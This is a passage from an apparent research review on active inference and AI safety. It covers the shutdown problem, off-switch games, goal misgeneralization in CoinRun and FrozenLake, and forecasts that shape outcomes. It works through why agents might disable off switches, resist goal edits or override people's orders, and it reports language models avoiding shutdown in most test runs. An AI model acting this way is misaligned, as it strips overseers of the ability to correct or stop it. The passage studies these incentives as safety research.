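The active inference agent acted to keep itself alive but did not try to control both food sources. This is mild evidence against the idea that such agents always seek more resources, though the agent couldn't store food or keep others from it. The grid also placed the only useful information at the food sources, so seeking information and seeking food led the agent to the same places. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect an active inference agent to explore widely if there is more to learn elsewhere.

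### When enough is enough

A homeostatic goal has a target value, such as a body temperature of 37 degrees, and an agent that has reached it seems to have no use for more resources. The essay *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* argues that building agents around several such goals would help with both alignment and safety. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, provides test environments for agents with such bounded goals, which existing safety tests had neglected.

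The usual reply is that an agent can always make it more likely that its goal stays satisfied. Suppose a robot has to keep the water in a tank at the right level. It can add guards and backup pumps to raise its chance of success from 99 percent to 99.9 or 99.99 percent. A maximizer that gets a reward of 1 for the right level gains a little from each improvement and never runs out of reasons to make another. The planner's risk depends on how sharp its preferences are:

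| Chance of the right level | Risk if $C$ is 99% | Risk if $C$ is 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 0.0822 |
| 99.9% | 0.0067 | 0.0059 |
| 99.99% | 0.0095 | 0.0004 |

With the softer preference, the planner stops adding guards at 99 percent, because more would make its score worse. Distribution matching can therefore restrain an agent in a way that a limit on reward does not. The robot still fails one time in a hundred, which is fine for a garden pond but not for surgery. With the sharper preference, the planner keeps adding guards, though each one improves its score much less than the one before.

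Even the robot with the softer preference has to keep future outcomes matched to that preference. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance at every later step that someone has removed the robot, and that the level is right only half the time without it. The overall chance of the right level is then 94.1 percent, which gives a risk of 0.057 nats per step. The robot can avoid this risk by preventing its removal.

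A designer can try to outweigh that incentive with another preference, much as other values keep most people from robbing banks. Suppose $C$ gives only a 1 percent probability to interfering with people, and the robot would have to interfere for a single step to make itself safe from removal. That step scores about 4.6 nats worse than leaving people alone. Being safe gains the robot 0.057 nats per step, which makes up the difference after 81 steps. The robot will therefore leave people alone if it plans 50 steps ahead and interfere if it plans 100 steps ahead.

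Limiting how far the robot plans limits its ability, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue for limiting ability in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study agents that maximize a fixed reward for outcomes, which only approximates what the designer wants. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about those wishes. The setup doesn't exclude bounded rewards. They point out that an untrained humanoid robot falls over, while a superintelligent one pursuing a random goal might rearrange the world beyond recognition. Limiting the agent's ability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable. The argument also applies to a planner with very sharp preferences, because it nearly maximizes such a reward. The proof doesn't directly cover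 planners with soft preferences, because they don't maximize expected reward.

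## Accepting correction and shutdown

The robot that looks after a water tank can do its job more reliably if it prevents people from removing it, but its owners also want it to stop when they tell it to. Simple machines don't pose this problem. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that doesn't represent the fact that people can shut it down and has no way to prevent them. If an agent understands its off switch and can interfere with it, whether it stops depends partly on what it prefers.

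### Paying an agent to stop

Soares and colleagues analyze an agent that acts once, sees whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets the usual utility for its work. If someone does, it gets a fixed utility for shutting down and less for carrying on. The agent will therefore obey the button, but it may use its first action to influence whether anyone presses it. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will give up some utility to prevent a press if the fixed utility is low enough, and to cause one if it is high enough.

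Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for its work and $c$ for shutting down. The programmers will press the shutdown button with probability 0.2, and the agent can give up 1 unit of reward either to block the button or to make sure someone presses it. Leaving the button alone has an expected reward of $8 + 0.2c$. Blocking it yields 9, which is better if $c$ is below 5. Forcing a press yields $c - 1$, which is better if $c$ is above 11.25. The agent leaves the button alone between these values, but the range narrows as the penalty for interfering shrinks. With no penalty, only a shutdown reward of exactly 10 gives the agent no reason to interfere. Setting this reward too high may be more dangerous than setting it too low, since an agent that can't reach its own button might do harm to make people press it.

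In this model, the agent becomes indifferent to the button if the payoff equals the most it could have earned by working. But an indifferent agent has no reason to repair a broken button or to check that the helpers it builds will stop too. Soares and colleagues want a corrigible agent to do both, and *Human Control* (2023) likewise counts an AI as shut down only if its subagents have shut down too. Penalties for interference don't satisfy Soares and colleagues, because the agent would still look for kinds of interference that the penalties don't cover.

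*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) instead proposes making shutdown the agent's goal. If such an agent escapes human control, it should press its own shutdown button rather than harm anyone. The paper accepts that the agent may have a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down, but argues that this problem is not so serious.

Thornley shows that the difficulty also arises for agents that don't maximize expected utility. When six conditions hold, an agent that cares whether the button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press, whichever it prefers. One of the conditions, Better Chances, requires an agent that prefers X to Y to also prefer a higher chance of X.

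Thornley tests whether an agent could have no preference about its shutdown button by imagining one whose job is to discover facts. The agent may have a short life or a long one, may discover between zero and five facts in either, and always prefers more facts in a life of the same length. If its preferences are transitive and have no gaps, it can be neutral between each short life and at most one long life, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairings of a short life with a long one. Patience makes an agent willing to give up more to prevent shutdown. An agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will also give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101.

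Thorstad replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this analysis leaves out what happens when someone asks the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it on command. Similarly, an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent may also care about respecting the request itself. This is a good reply for agents that care what people want, but it gives other agents no reason to stop.

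### Letting a better-informed person decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an agent that does care will defer. A robot has a plan but is uncertain of its value to a person. It can carry out the plan immediately, switch itself off, or tell the person and wait. The person knows the plan's value and switches the robot off if that value is negative.

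Suppose the robot thinks the plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average, because the person will stop the plan if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is strictly best whenever the robot considers both good and bad values possible and the person chooses rationally. But the advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. It is 4 in this example, 0.1 if the robot is 99 percent sure that the plan is good, and zero if it is certain.

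People also make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly 5 percent of the time, the robot waits for the person's decision only while it is less than 95 percent sure that the plan is good. Above that threshold, it bypasses the switch because it trusts its own judgment more than the person's. This is sometimes the right behavior, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer its off switch to a toddler riding alone.

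The robot defers because the press is evidence about the plan. If the person pressed 20 percent of the time regardless of the plan's value, the press would provide no information about the plan. Waiting would then be worth only 1.6, and the robot would act immediately.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it then becomes less useful. In simulations, usefulness fell more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent can be corrigible for a single round of the game even when it can't observe everything. It also proves a limit on the probability of violations over longer periods if the agent's learning and planning errors are small.

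*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the original result assumes an agent that already tries to maximize the person's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. The paper proposes a way to make an agent with almost any goal accept updates. The original result also assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on where an agent gets its information and how well calibrated its confidence is.

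### A button and a preference distribution

Suppose an active inference planner can leave its off switch alone or disable it. It can see whether it is on or off and has nothing else to learn, so only the risk term matters. Its designer has set $C(\text{off})$, the preferred probability of being off. For now, assume that a press always works and is equally likely whatever the agent is doing.

| $C(\text{off})$ | Chance that people press | Score if it leaves the switch alone | Score if it disables the switch |
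|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 20% | 2.26 | 0.000001 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.38 | 0.22 |

In the first row, the agent disables the switch. Lowering $C(\text{off})$ to one in a trillion raises the penalty for leaving the switch alone from 2.26 to 5.03 nats, and the penalty grows without limit as $C(\text{off})$ approaches zero. A designer could easily cause this by accident. Listing every outcome the robot should produce but forgetting "off" effectively gives "off" a probability of zero, and the agent will then accept any finite penalty to rule out a press. A reward maximizer with bounded, discounted rewards can lose only a finite amount by being off, so in this respect the planner can be worse.

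At $C(\text{off}) = 0.2$, the agent leaves the switch alone if people will press it 20 percent of the time. Because the agent is matching a distribution, 20 percent is a target rather than a limit. If people would press only 5 percent of the time, the agent can lower its score by 0.09 nats by getting itself switched off more often. If it expects a press more than half the time, it disables the switch, though this is presumably when people have the most reason to want a press.

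Soares and colleagues could make their agent indifferent between work and shutdown by giving both the same value. Giving "on" and "off" the same preferred probability would instead make the planner act so as to be off half the time. To remove its reason to interfere with the switch, the designer would have to make $C(\text{off})$ match the planner's forecast of how often people would press the switch if it didn't interfere. Even then, the planner would have no reason to repair a broken switch.

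The planner with $C(\text{off}) = 0.2$ also violates Better Chances. It prefers being on for certain (0.22) to being off for certain (1.61), yet it prefers a 20 percent chance of being off to both. Thornley's first theorem therefore doesn't apply to it. But the planner still isn't safe, because it interferes whenever the chance of a press is too far from 20 percent.

Now suppose that a press only sends the agent a request to stop, which it can ignore. After a press, the agent's choice alone determines whether it turns off. Ignoring the request has the lower score, 0.22 against 1.61 for obeying, so the same agent that left its switch alone now refuses to stop. Its designer can fix this by making the preferences depend on the request, as in the case of Thorstad's dog. If "off" has a preferred probability of 99 percent after a press, obeying scores 0.01 and refusing scores 4.61. But the designer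 then has to decide how often the agent should prefer to receive such requests, which brings back the quota problem.

A planner can also defer for the reason in the off-switch game, if its preferences are about what happens to the person. Let $C$ assign 70 percent to "helped", 29 percent to "nothing happens" and 1 percent to "harmed", and suppose again that the plan has a 60 percent chance of helping and a 40 percent chance of harming. Acting immediately scores 1.38, switching off scores 1.24, and waiting for a well-informed person to decide scores 0.04, so the agent waits because that option has the lowest score.

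The agent will wait even if it is certain that the plan is good and knows that the person wrongly stops good plans 5 percent of the time. Waiting then scores 0.20 and acting 0.36, where lower is better. This deference depends on soft preferences, which also give the agent a reason to leave nearly a third of its useful work undone. If the designer raises the preference for "helped" to 99.9 percent and lowers the one for "nothing happens" to 0.09 percent, acting scores 0.001 and waiting 0.153, so the agent bypasses the person, as a confident reward maximizer would.

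A surprise-minimizing agent has no $C(\text{off})$ to set, but it may have an incentive to stop early, like the SMiRL agents that ended their Tetris games. This is not corrigibility, because the agent would have that incentive whether or not anyone asked it to stop.

### Are preferences easier to correct if they are beliefs?

Active inference stores an agent's preferences as probabilities, in the same model as its beliefs about the world. Whether the agent lets people correct its goals as easily as its mistakes depends on what those probabilities stand for.

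Suppose a robot's $C$ assigns 95 percent probability to a warm room, and its owner wants to change this to 95 percent for a cool room. The robot predicts that after the change it would keep the room cool 95 percent of the time. Under its current $C$, this future has a risk of 2.65 nats per step, compared with zero if it prevents the change and keeps matching its present preferences. The owner can easily edit the number, but the robot has the same reason to resist as a reward maximizer whose programmers want to change its reward.

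The robot could instead treat "the temperature my owner wants" as a hidden state of the world and prefer that the room match it. A request for a cool room is then evidence about that state, like a thermometer reading, and the robot gains nothing by ignoring it. A reward maximizer with the same uncertainty about its owner's wishes would behave similarly. Both robots cooperate because they are uncertain about something they care about, and how they store their preferences makes no difference.

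The information term gives the robot an extra reason to ask. If the robot is 60 percent sure which of two temperatures its owner wants, a question with a reliable answer provides 0.67 nats of expected information. This falls to 0.056 nats when the robot is 99 percent sure and 0.008 when it is 99.9 percent sure. At some point, even a small delay or annoyance outweighs the value of this information.

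A robot can also be curious about what people want without obeying them. If it cuts the wire behind its off switch, it can still see whether someone presses the switch, so it learns just as much. It will stop after the press only if its preferences favor stopping, and the information term, if anything, favors staying on.

Preferences learned from people may also be slow to change. Suppose the robot's owner asked for a warm room on 980 of 1,000 days. If the robot treats a new request for a cool room as one more data point, its estimate that the owner prefers warmth falls only from 98 percent to 97.9 percent. The designer can give explicit requests more weight by assigning them higher precision, but has to choose that weighting in advance.

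Soares and colleagues raise a more basic objection to relying on uncertainty. An agent can be unsure what its goal is but sure how to find out. They imagine an agent that aims to maximize people's internal satisfaction but is uncertain what provides it. The agent would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist being stopped from drugging people. Complaints might change its estimates of what satisfies people, but it would still use satisfaction as the standard. An agent that learns people's preferences would resist correction in the same way if its rule for learning them were wrong.

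### Proposals for safe agents

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most detailed proposal for aligning agents through active inference. The agent would learn a model of the people around it, including each person's model of the world. The proposal defines a person's well-being as the log probability of their experiences under their own model, and harm as the negative of this quantity. The agent's only built-in preference would be for low harm.

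They illustrate this with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require robots not to harm people, to obey orders, and to protect themselves, in that order of priority. Only the law against harm is built in. The agent should learn to obey because disobedience harms people in the sense just defined. If someone thinks there is a 95 percent chance that the agent will follow an order, disobedience causes 3.0 nats of harm and obedience only 0.05. The agent may also learn to protect itself, since it has to exist to prevent harm.

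An agent like this obeys people only as a way to improve their well-being. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that it would do what makes people better off even against their explicit orders, and that it might deceive them for their own good. They recommend limiting its ability to intervene until it understands better than any human what benefits people. But a robot in the off-switch game has the least reason to listen to people at roughly that point. The proposal seems better suited to making an agent helpful than to ensuring that people can stop it.

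The definition of well-being is also a problem because it lets the robot reduce the harm it causes by lowering people's expectations. If the person gets used to being ignored and expects obedience only half the time, disobedience causes just 0.69 nats of harm. To avoid this, the robot would have to distinguish what people want from what they have learned to expect, and as the umbrella example showed, behavior alone may not reveal the difference.

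Da Costa and colleagues present all this as a conceptual sketch. They cite AXIOM, a system that learned arcade games within 10,000 steps, as evidence that agents can learn the structure of simple worlds. The safety argument also depends on agents being able to represent other agents with different models, an ability that "remains to be developed".

Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, proposes writing an agent's beliefs and preferences in ordinary language and having a large language model reason about them. Wen argues that in complex environments, the usual tables of numbers become as hard to interpret as neural network weights. In Wen's design, groups of agents pass preferences down a hierarchy with human values at the top, and people can read and revise those preferences. This could make a missing or badly chosen preference much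 easier to notice. But Wen recognizes that a model may learn to produce statements that sound safe but don't govern what it does.

Wen also claims that the drive to minimize surprise promotes corrigibility. The button example suggests otherwise, because an agent that gives "off" a probability of one in a million would find being off extremely surprising, at 13.8 nats. Wen does expect self-preservation to emerge in these systems, and recommends watching for survival strategies among agents due for replacement. The proposed tests would use visual pattern puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus benchmark and measure how agents respond to human feedback mid-task. Wen describes the predictions as hypothetical and reports no results.

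In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) asks what it would take for a machine to value anything, and argues that a conventional digital agent can't have a motive to revise its most basic objective, because the program that contains the objective also determines all of the agent's motives. Living things can revise even quite deep goals. Kiefer thinks this is because random physical variation in their bodies is also uncertainty in their beliefs and desires, and that machines would need hardware with the same property. Such a machine might not cling to its goals or even to its own survival.

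An agent with flexible goals might be easier to correct, but its goals could also change in ways people don't want, such as losing its willingness to stop. Kiefer regards this kind of motivation as necessary for genuine alignment but accepts that it isn't enough for agreement on particular values, since by that standard plankton would be deeply aligned with people. The argument is philosophical, and Kiefer doesn't test it.

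As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether an active inference agent interferes with its off switch. Thorstad discusses two such tests on language models. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 percent or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to let the shutdown happen.

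Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between shorter and longer lives. The agents collected coins and could press a button to postpone their shutdown. They learned to choose each available lifespan almost equally often, while collecting nearly as many coins as possible within it. Thorstad objects that such agents can give up many coins. If the button extends a life from two steps to five, the agent will decline to press it about half the time, however many coins the extra steps would provide.

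A similar grid world would be an easy first test for an active inference planner. If people press the off button 20 percent of the time, the planner should take extra steps to disable the button when $C(\text{off})$ is one in a million and leave it alone when $C(\text{off})$ is 0.2. If the experimenters then lower the rate of presses to 5 percent, the planner with $C(\text{off}) = 0.2$ should start looking for ways to get itself switched off.

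## Carrying the wrong goal into new situations

People can correct or switch off a robot only once they notice something is wrong. Goal misgeneralization is hard to notice in advance, because the agent does what its designers want in every situation they trained it on. The standard demonstration is a 2021 experiment with a simple video game called CoinRun.

### A coin that was always on the right

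In CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the level. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the enemies and reached the right-hand end, but they generally ignored the coin.

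The agents often picked up the coin by accident, which makes raw success rates misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels. A program that cycled between moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent's small lead may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than a partly learned goal of getting the coin.

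When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. If an agent that ignores the coin still gets it about 55 percent of the time in those levels, it misses the coin in only about 0.9 percent of all training levels. This lowers its average reward by about 0.09 out of 10, which was apparently enough to change what the agents learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of each level could find coins anywhere.

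Variety doesn't always help so quickly. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, agents learned to go to the corner. Even when the cheese could be anywhere in a region around the corner, they kept relying on location unless that region was quite large.

### Why the reward did not settle it

On the original CoinRun levels, an agent earns the same reward whether it follows the rule "get the coin" or "go to the right." More training on those levels can't distinguish the two rules, because training only determines behavior in the situations the agent sees. Its behavior elsewhere depends on which rule its network and learning algorithm make it more likely to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect this to be a rule that is simpler to learn or gives more frequent feedback.

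Another of their mazes shows that the goal an agent learns can be arbitrary. They trained an agent to find a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time. The training data never required the agent to distinguish color from shape, so neither choice is a mistake by that standard.

Researchers also have to distinguish goal misgeneralization from incompetence. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how surprising an agent's behavior is under a model of an agent pursuing some goal and under a model of a fixed rule that reacts to whatever is in front of it. They tested this on artificial paths through a grid. Paths that led competently to the goal's old location had a surprise of 14.1 under the goal model and 30 under the fixed-rule model. For paths that wandered at random when the start had moved, the figures were 72 and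 69, so the fixed-rule model explained them slightly better.

### A preference for the wrong state

The designer of an active inference planner writes the goal into $C$ instead of having a network learn it from rewards. This helps avoid the problem only if the planner's model has a state that represents what the designer thinks it represents.

Suppose a planner learns its hidden states from the original CoinRun levels, and one of these states is active whenever the agent finishes a level. The designer takes this state to mean "at the coin" and gives it a preferred probability of 99 percent. According to the model, an agent in this state sees the end wall 99 percent of the time but sees the coin only 90 percent of the time, because the coin is easy to miss. In other states, it sees a wall 1 percent of the time and mistakes something else for a coin 10 percent of the time.

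Now suppose someone moves the coin to the middle of the level. If the preferred state and the alternative start out equally likely, the probability of the preferred state becomes 8 percent after seeing the coin without the wall, and 92 percent after seeing the wall without the coin. Going to the wall has a lower risk (0.11 nats) than going to the coin (3.94 nats), so the planner walks past the coin.

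Writing down $C$ doesn't prevent this error, and sharper preferences make the planner pursue the wall more strongly. The reward-trained CoinRun agent had a similar fault in its critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Langosco and colleagues checked the critic's estimates on 950 images and found high values at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. A planner's designer could run a similar check by showing its model a wall without a coin, but would first have to think of testing the wall and the coin separately.

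### A preference the agent has learned

The designer may also let the agent learn $C$. In *Active inference: demystified and compared*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) let an agent do this in a version of FrozenLake, a small game with nine squares. The agent starts in a corner, and somewhere on the ice there is a Frisbee to fetch and a hole to avoid. The agent started with no preference between good, bad and neutral scores, and came to prefer whatever it observed most often.

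Some agents fell into the hole first, kept observing the bad score that came with it, and learned to prefer that score. Others found the Frisbee first and learned to seek it. In a further test, where the agent also had an incentive to explore, it went straight to the hole after five trials. If each observation adds one to a count that starts at one, five falls raise the preferred probability of the bad score to 75 percent.

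According to Sajid and colleagues, the agent has concluded, "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes", and its later behavior is consistent with that, so they don't regard it as a malfunction. They acknowledge that the behavior would be undesirable for someone who wanted the agent to do a particular job.

The hole seeker had no evidence that holes were bad, so it isn't a perfect example of goal misgeneralization. But better evidence may not be enough to prevent misgeneralization. Suppose an agent learns $C$ by watching 1,000 successful CoinRun games, all of which end with the coin and the wall together. It starts with a count of one for each of four possible endings: both objects, only the coin, only the wall, and neither. After the games, "only the coin" and "only the wall" still have a count of one each, which gives each a probability of about 0.1 percent. When the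 coin is no longer at the wall, the agent has no preference between finding the coin and finding the wall, so some incidental difference will decide which one it pursues.

A designer can prevent this error by writing the preference distribution $C$ by hand and keeping it fixed, but must remember to list "only the coin" and give it a high probability. A hand-written $C$ does not rule out the other two errors discussed here.

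### A network that copies the planner

Planning is slow, so a designer may train a neural network to imitate the planner and let the network act instead. Suppose the planner has a perfect model of coins and the right $C$, but the network learns from the planner's choices on the original CoinRun levels. The planner always goes right on those levels, so "go right" predicts its choices about as well as "go to the coin". The network may therefore learn to go right, even though the planner's $C$ is correct.

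The closest experimental evidence comes from the CoinRun agent, whose policy network and critic learned different goals, neither of which was to reach the coin. The policy learned from the critic's estimates, roughly as an imitating network would learn from a planner. The critic gave the highest value to being just left of the end wall, where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. A policy that shared the critic's goal would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but this one kept going right in all 114 cases.

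A written $C$ can still help if the network only generates candidate plans and the planner scores them. The planner will reject a plan that misses the coin if it has a better one. If 1 percent of the network's plans go to the coin, a batch of 512 independent plans will almost certainly include one that does. If only 0.1 percent do, the chance falls to 40 percent. Adding some random plans gives the planner options that the network would never generate.

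### Soft, hard and step-by-step goals

Even a correct and fixed $C$ can be written in different ways, and Torresan and colleagues tested how much this matters. Their agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the bottom right corner. They could see where they were but had to learn what each action did. Each episode allowed four moves, so there were 256 possible plans, six of which reached the goal.

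Some agents had a hard goal of one square, and others had a soft goal that also favored nearby squares. Within each group, some kept the same goal throughout and others had a separate target for each step. The researchers trained ten agents of each of the four kinds for 200 episodes.

All the agents with hard, step-by-step goals succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. Those with soft, step-by-step goals took longer and still failed occasionally. Without intermediate targets, success dropped sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, with at least 60 percent of the agents reaching the goal in most later episodes. Soft goals did very slightly better in this case, with the agents at the goal 15 percent of the time against 14.2 percent for hard goals. (The maximum is presumably 20 percent, since an agent can be at the goal only in the last of an episode's five steps.)

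The failures come partly from a flaw in the risk term, which can make a plan look good because the agent doesn't know where it leads. Suppose a hard goal puts 99 percent of the preferred probability on the target square and divides the rest equally among the other eight. The table compares a plan that the agent knows will reach the goal on its fourth move with one that might leave the agent on any of the nine squares after each move.

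| Preferences | Total risk of the known plan | Total risk of the unfamiliar plan |
|---|---|---|
| One goal throughout | 20.1 | 15.0 |
| A target for each step | 0.04 | 15.0 |

When the agent has the same goal at every step, the known plan incurs a large penalty for each of the three squares it passes through before the goal. The unfamiliar plan scores better because at every step the agent thinks it might already be at the goal. Setting a target for each step removes the penalty on the known plan.

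Another part of the agents' calculation, a measure of how well each plan fits their model and observations, counted against unfamiliar plans but didn't fully cancel the effect. The agents also chose each move by pooling all the plans that began with it, as in the standard scheme, which kept many episodes from failing. Torresan and colleagues point out that the flaw usefully leads agents to try plans they know little about. But in a new environment nearly every plan is unfamiliar, so an agent with exactly the right goal may choose an action mainly because it can't predict the result.

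Step-by-step targets have a different weakness. Agents given them learned one route and kept to it, whereas agents without them eventually discovered all six. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the second group might cope better if something blocked a route, but they didn't test this. A designer who writes "be in the middle square at step three" has put a feature of the training layout into $C$, and an agent that follows it will have the wrong target when the layout changes.

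### Swapping the goal and the hole

Sajid and colleagues tested what happens when the environment changes. They ran active inference and reward-based agents on FrozenLake for 500 episodes, giving 100 points for each episode in which the agent reached the Frisbee. One version stayed the same throughout, while in the other the Frisbee and the hole swapped places at episodes 21, 121, 141, 251 and 451. Q-learning estimates the return of each action directly from experience, while the Bayesian agent learns a model and plans with it.

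| Agent | Average score, no changes | Average score, five swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random actions | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Q-learning, random actions phased out | 80.4 | 65.1 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

After the first swap, the reward-based agents did badly for about 40 episodes. The active inference agent failed once and then recovered. One failure for each of the five swaps accounts for all of the point it lost.

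This is a large difference, but the active inference agent had an advantage built into its model. Sajid and colleagues had given it a hidden state for the layout, with the experiment's two layouts as the only possible values. After a single fall, it could infer that the other layout now applied. The Bayesian agent had no such state, so it needed enough new evidence to outweigh everything it had collected for the old location, and each swap took longer to learn than the last. Sajid and colleagues accept that a Bayesian agent with a richer model might do as well. The result is good evidence that it helps to model how a situation can change, which a designer can do with either kind of objective.

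When the layout stayed fixed and the researchers converted rewards into preferences, the two model-based agents behaved almost identically. With a reward for the Frisbee and a penalty for the hole, the Bayesian agent scored 99.8 and the active inference agent 99.5, and both took about three moves. With only a penalty for the hole, both scored zero. Their models limited the hole to two possible locations, so they avoided both and wandered until time ran out.

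### AXIOM and its games

*AXIOM* (2025) presents a much more capable active inference agent, which learns from screen pixels. The agent divides each image into objects, sorts them into types by color and shape, and describes their movement with a growing collection of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing. It then learns which encounters between objects change their motion or produce a reward.

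The researchers gave AXIOM 10,000 steps in each of ten simple games and compared it with two strong reinforcement learners, BBF and DreamerV3. BBF learns without a model of the world, while DreamerV3 learns one with a neural network. AXIOM had a higher average score than both in six games and tied with the better of them in two. It did worse than both in Cross, where the player must cross a busy road, and Drive, where the player must avoid other cars. The table gives the average total reward over ten runs in six of the games.

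| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |

Removing the information gain term raised AXIOM's average score in eight of the ten games, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Without the term, AXIOM beat both competitors in nine games. *AXIOM* explains that the term led the agent into informative situations where it lost points. AXIOM's lead therefore seems to come mainly from its model of objects. Without the term, AXIOM is essentially a planner that maximizes predicted reward, so a reward maximizer with the same model might do just as well.

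AXIOM treats reward as one of the things its model predicts, and it prefers plans with high predicted reward. Sajid's agent also observed its score and preferred good scores. This common way of setting preferences brings back the CoinRun problem. If $C$ only favors high reward, the agent has to learn what reward depends on, and it can't learn whether the coin or the wall matters from levels where the coin is always beside the wall.

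AXIOM does make such a mistake easier to find. Its model stores positions, colors and shapes in a readable form, and the researchers could plot where on the screen it predicted gains or losses of points. Someone who trained it on CoinRun could use such a plot to see whether it predicted reward wherever the coin was or only at the right-hand end of the level.

To test how AXIOM handles change, the researchers altered the color or shape of every object halfway through training. In Explode, the game whose results they show, new shapes did little harm because AXIOM still recognized the objects. When the colors changed, it treated the objects as unknown types and learned their behavior again, so its score dipped slightly and then recovered. The researchers could avoid the dip by setting AXIOM in advance to identify objects by shape. Like the agent that chose the yellow gem, AXIOM relied more on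 color than on shape, but when the color was unfamiliar, it started learning again instead of pursuing the wrong object.

The hardest part of the CoinRun experiment was that the agents had finished learning before the coin moved. In AXIOM's tests and the FrozenLake swaps, the agent kept receiving rewards or scores after the change, so it could discover its mistake and learn from it. To find out whether an active inference agent has learned the right goal, researchers would have to change the environment and stop showing the agent the score.

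All of these tests are also very small in scale compared with current AI systems. FrozenLake has nine squares, and AXIOM's games consist of single-colored shapes. AXIOM's model has at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. This efficiency depends on assumptions about objects that the researchers built in by hand, and they have not yet extended the method to games as complex as Atari's or Minecraft. Even de Vries, who argues for active inference, acknowledges that systems based on large language models already match or exceed human experts at tasks such as writing code.

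## Systems trained only to predict

During pretraining, a language model has neither a reward nor a preference distribution. It can lower its average surprise only by predicting better, because its outputs don't change the text it is trained on. It may learn a lot about how people influence each other, but influencing anyone would not improve its score.

Training would give a system trained only to predict a reason to change the world only if the system's outputs affect the data that later determines its score, and the training credits the system for that effect. The first condition is fairly easy to meet, since people publish what language models write and act on their advice. Whether training meets the second depends on details of the algorithm that are easy to overlook.

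### A forecast that changes the odds

Suppose a website forecasts whether a concert will sell out, and people are keener to buy tickets if they expect it to. If the website publishes a probability of $p$, the concert sells out with probability

$$q = 0.1 + 0.8p$$

The website's score is its log loss, its average surprise at the outcome. As with the dark room, this loss is the entropy of the outcome plus a penalty for the gap between the forecast and the true probability.

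| Forecast | Chance of selling out | Entropy | Penalty for the gap | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 | 74% | 0.573 | 0.011 | 0.584 |
| 0.95 | 86% | 0.405 | 0.059 | 0.464 |
| 0.99 | 89.2% | 0.342 | 0.164 | 0.506 |

Only a forecast of 0.5 equals the probability it produces. A forecast of 0.95 is nine percentage points too high, but its loss is 0.46, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 0.5, because it makes the outcome fairly predictable. The loss is lowest for a forecast of about 0.96 or about 0.04, the latter of which keeps most of the audience away. Even a small move from 0.5 in either direction lowers the loss, although it makes the forecast inaccurate.

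Whether a learner finds the better-scoring forecasts depends on how it calculates the effect of changing $p$. The full slope of the loss is

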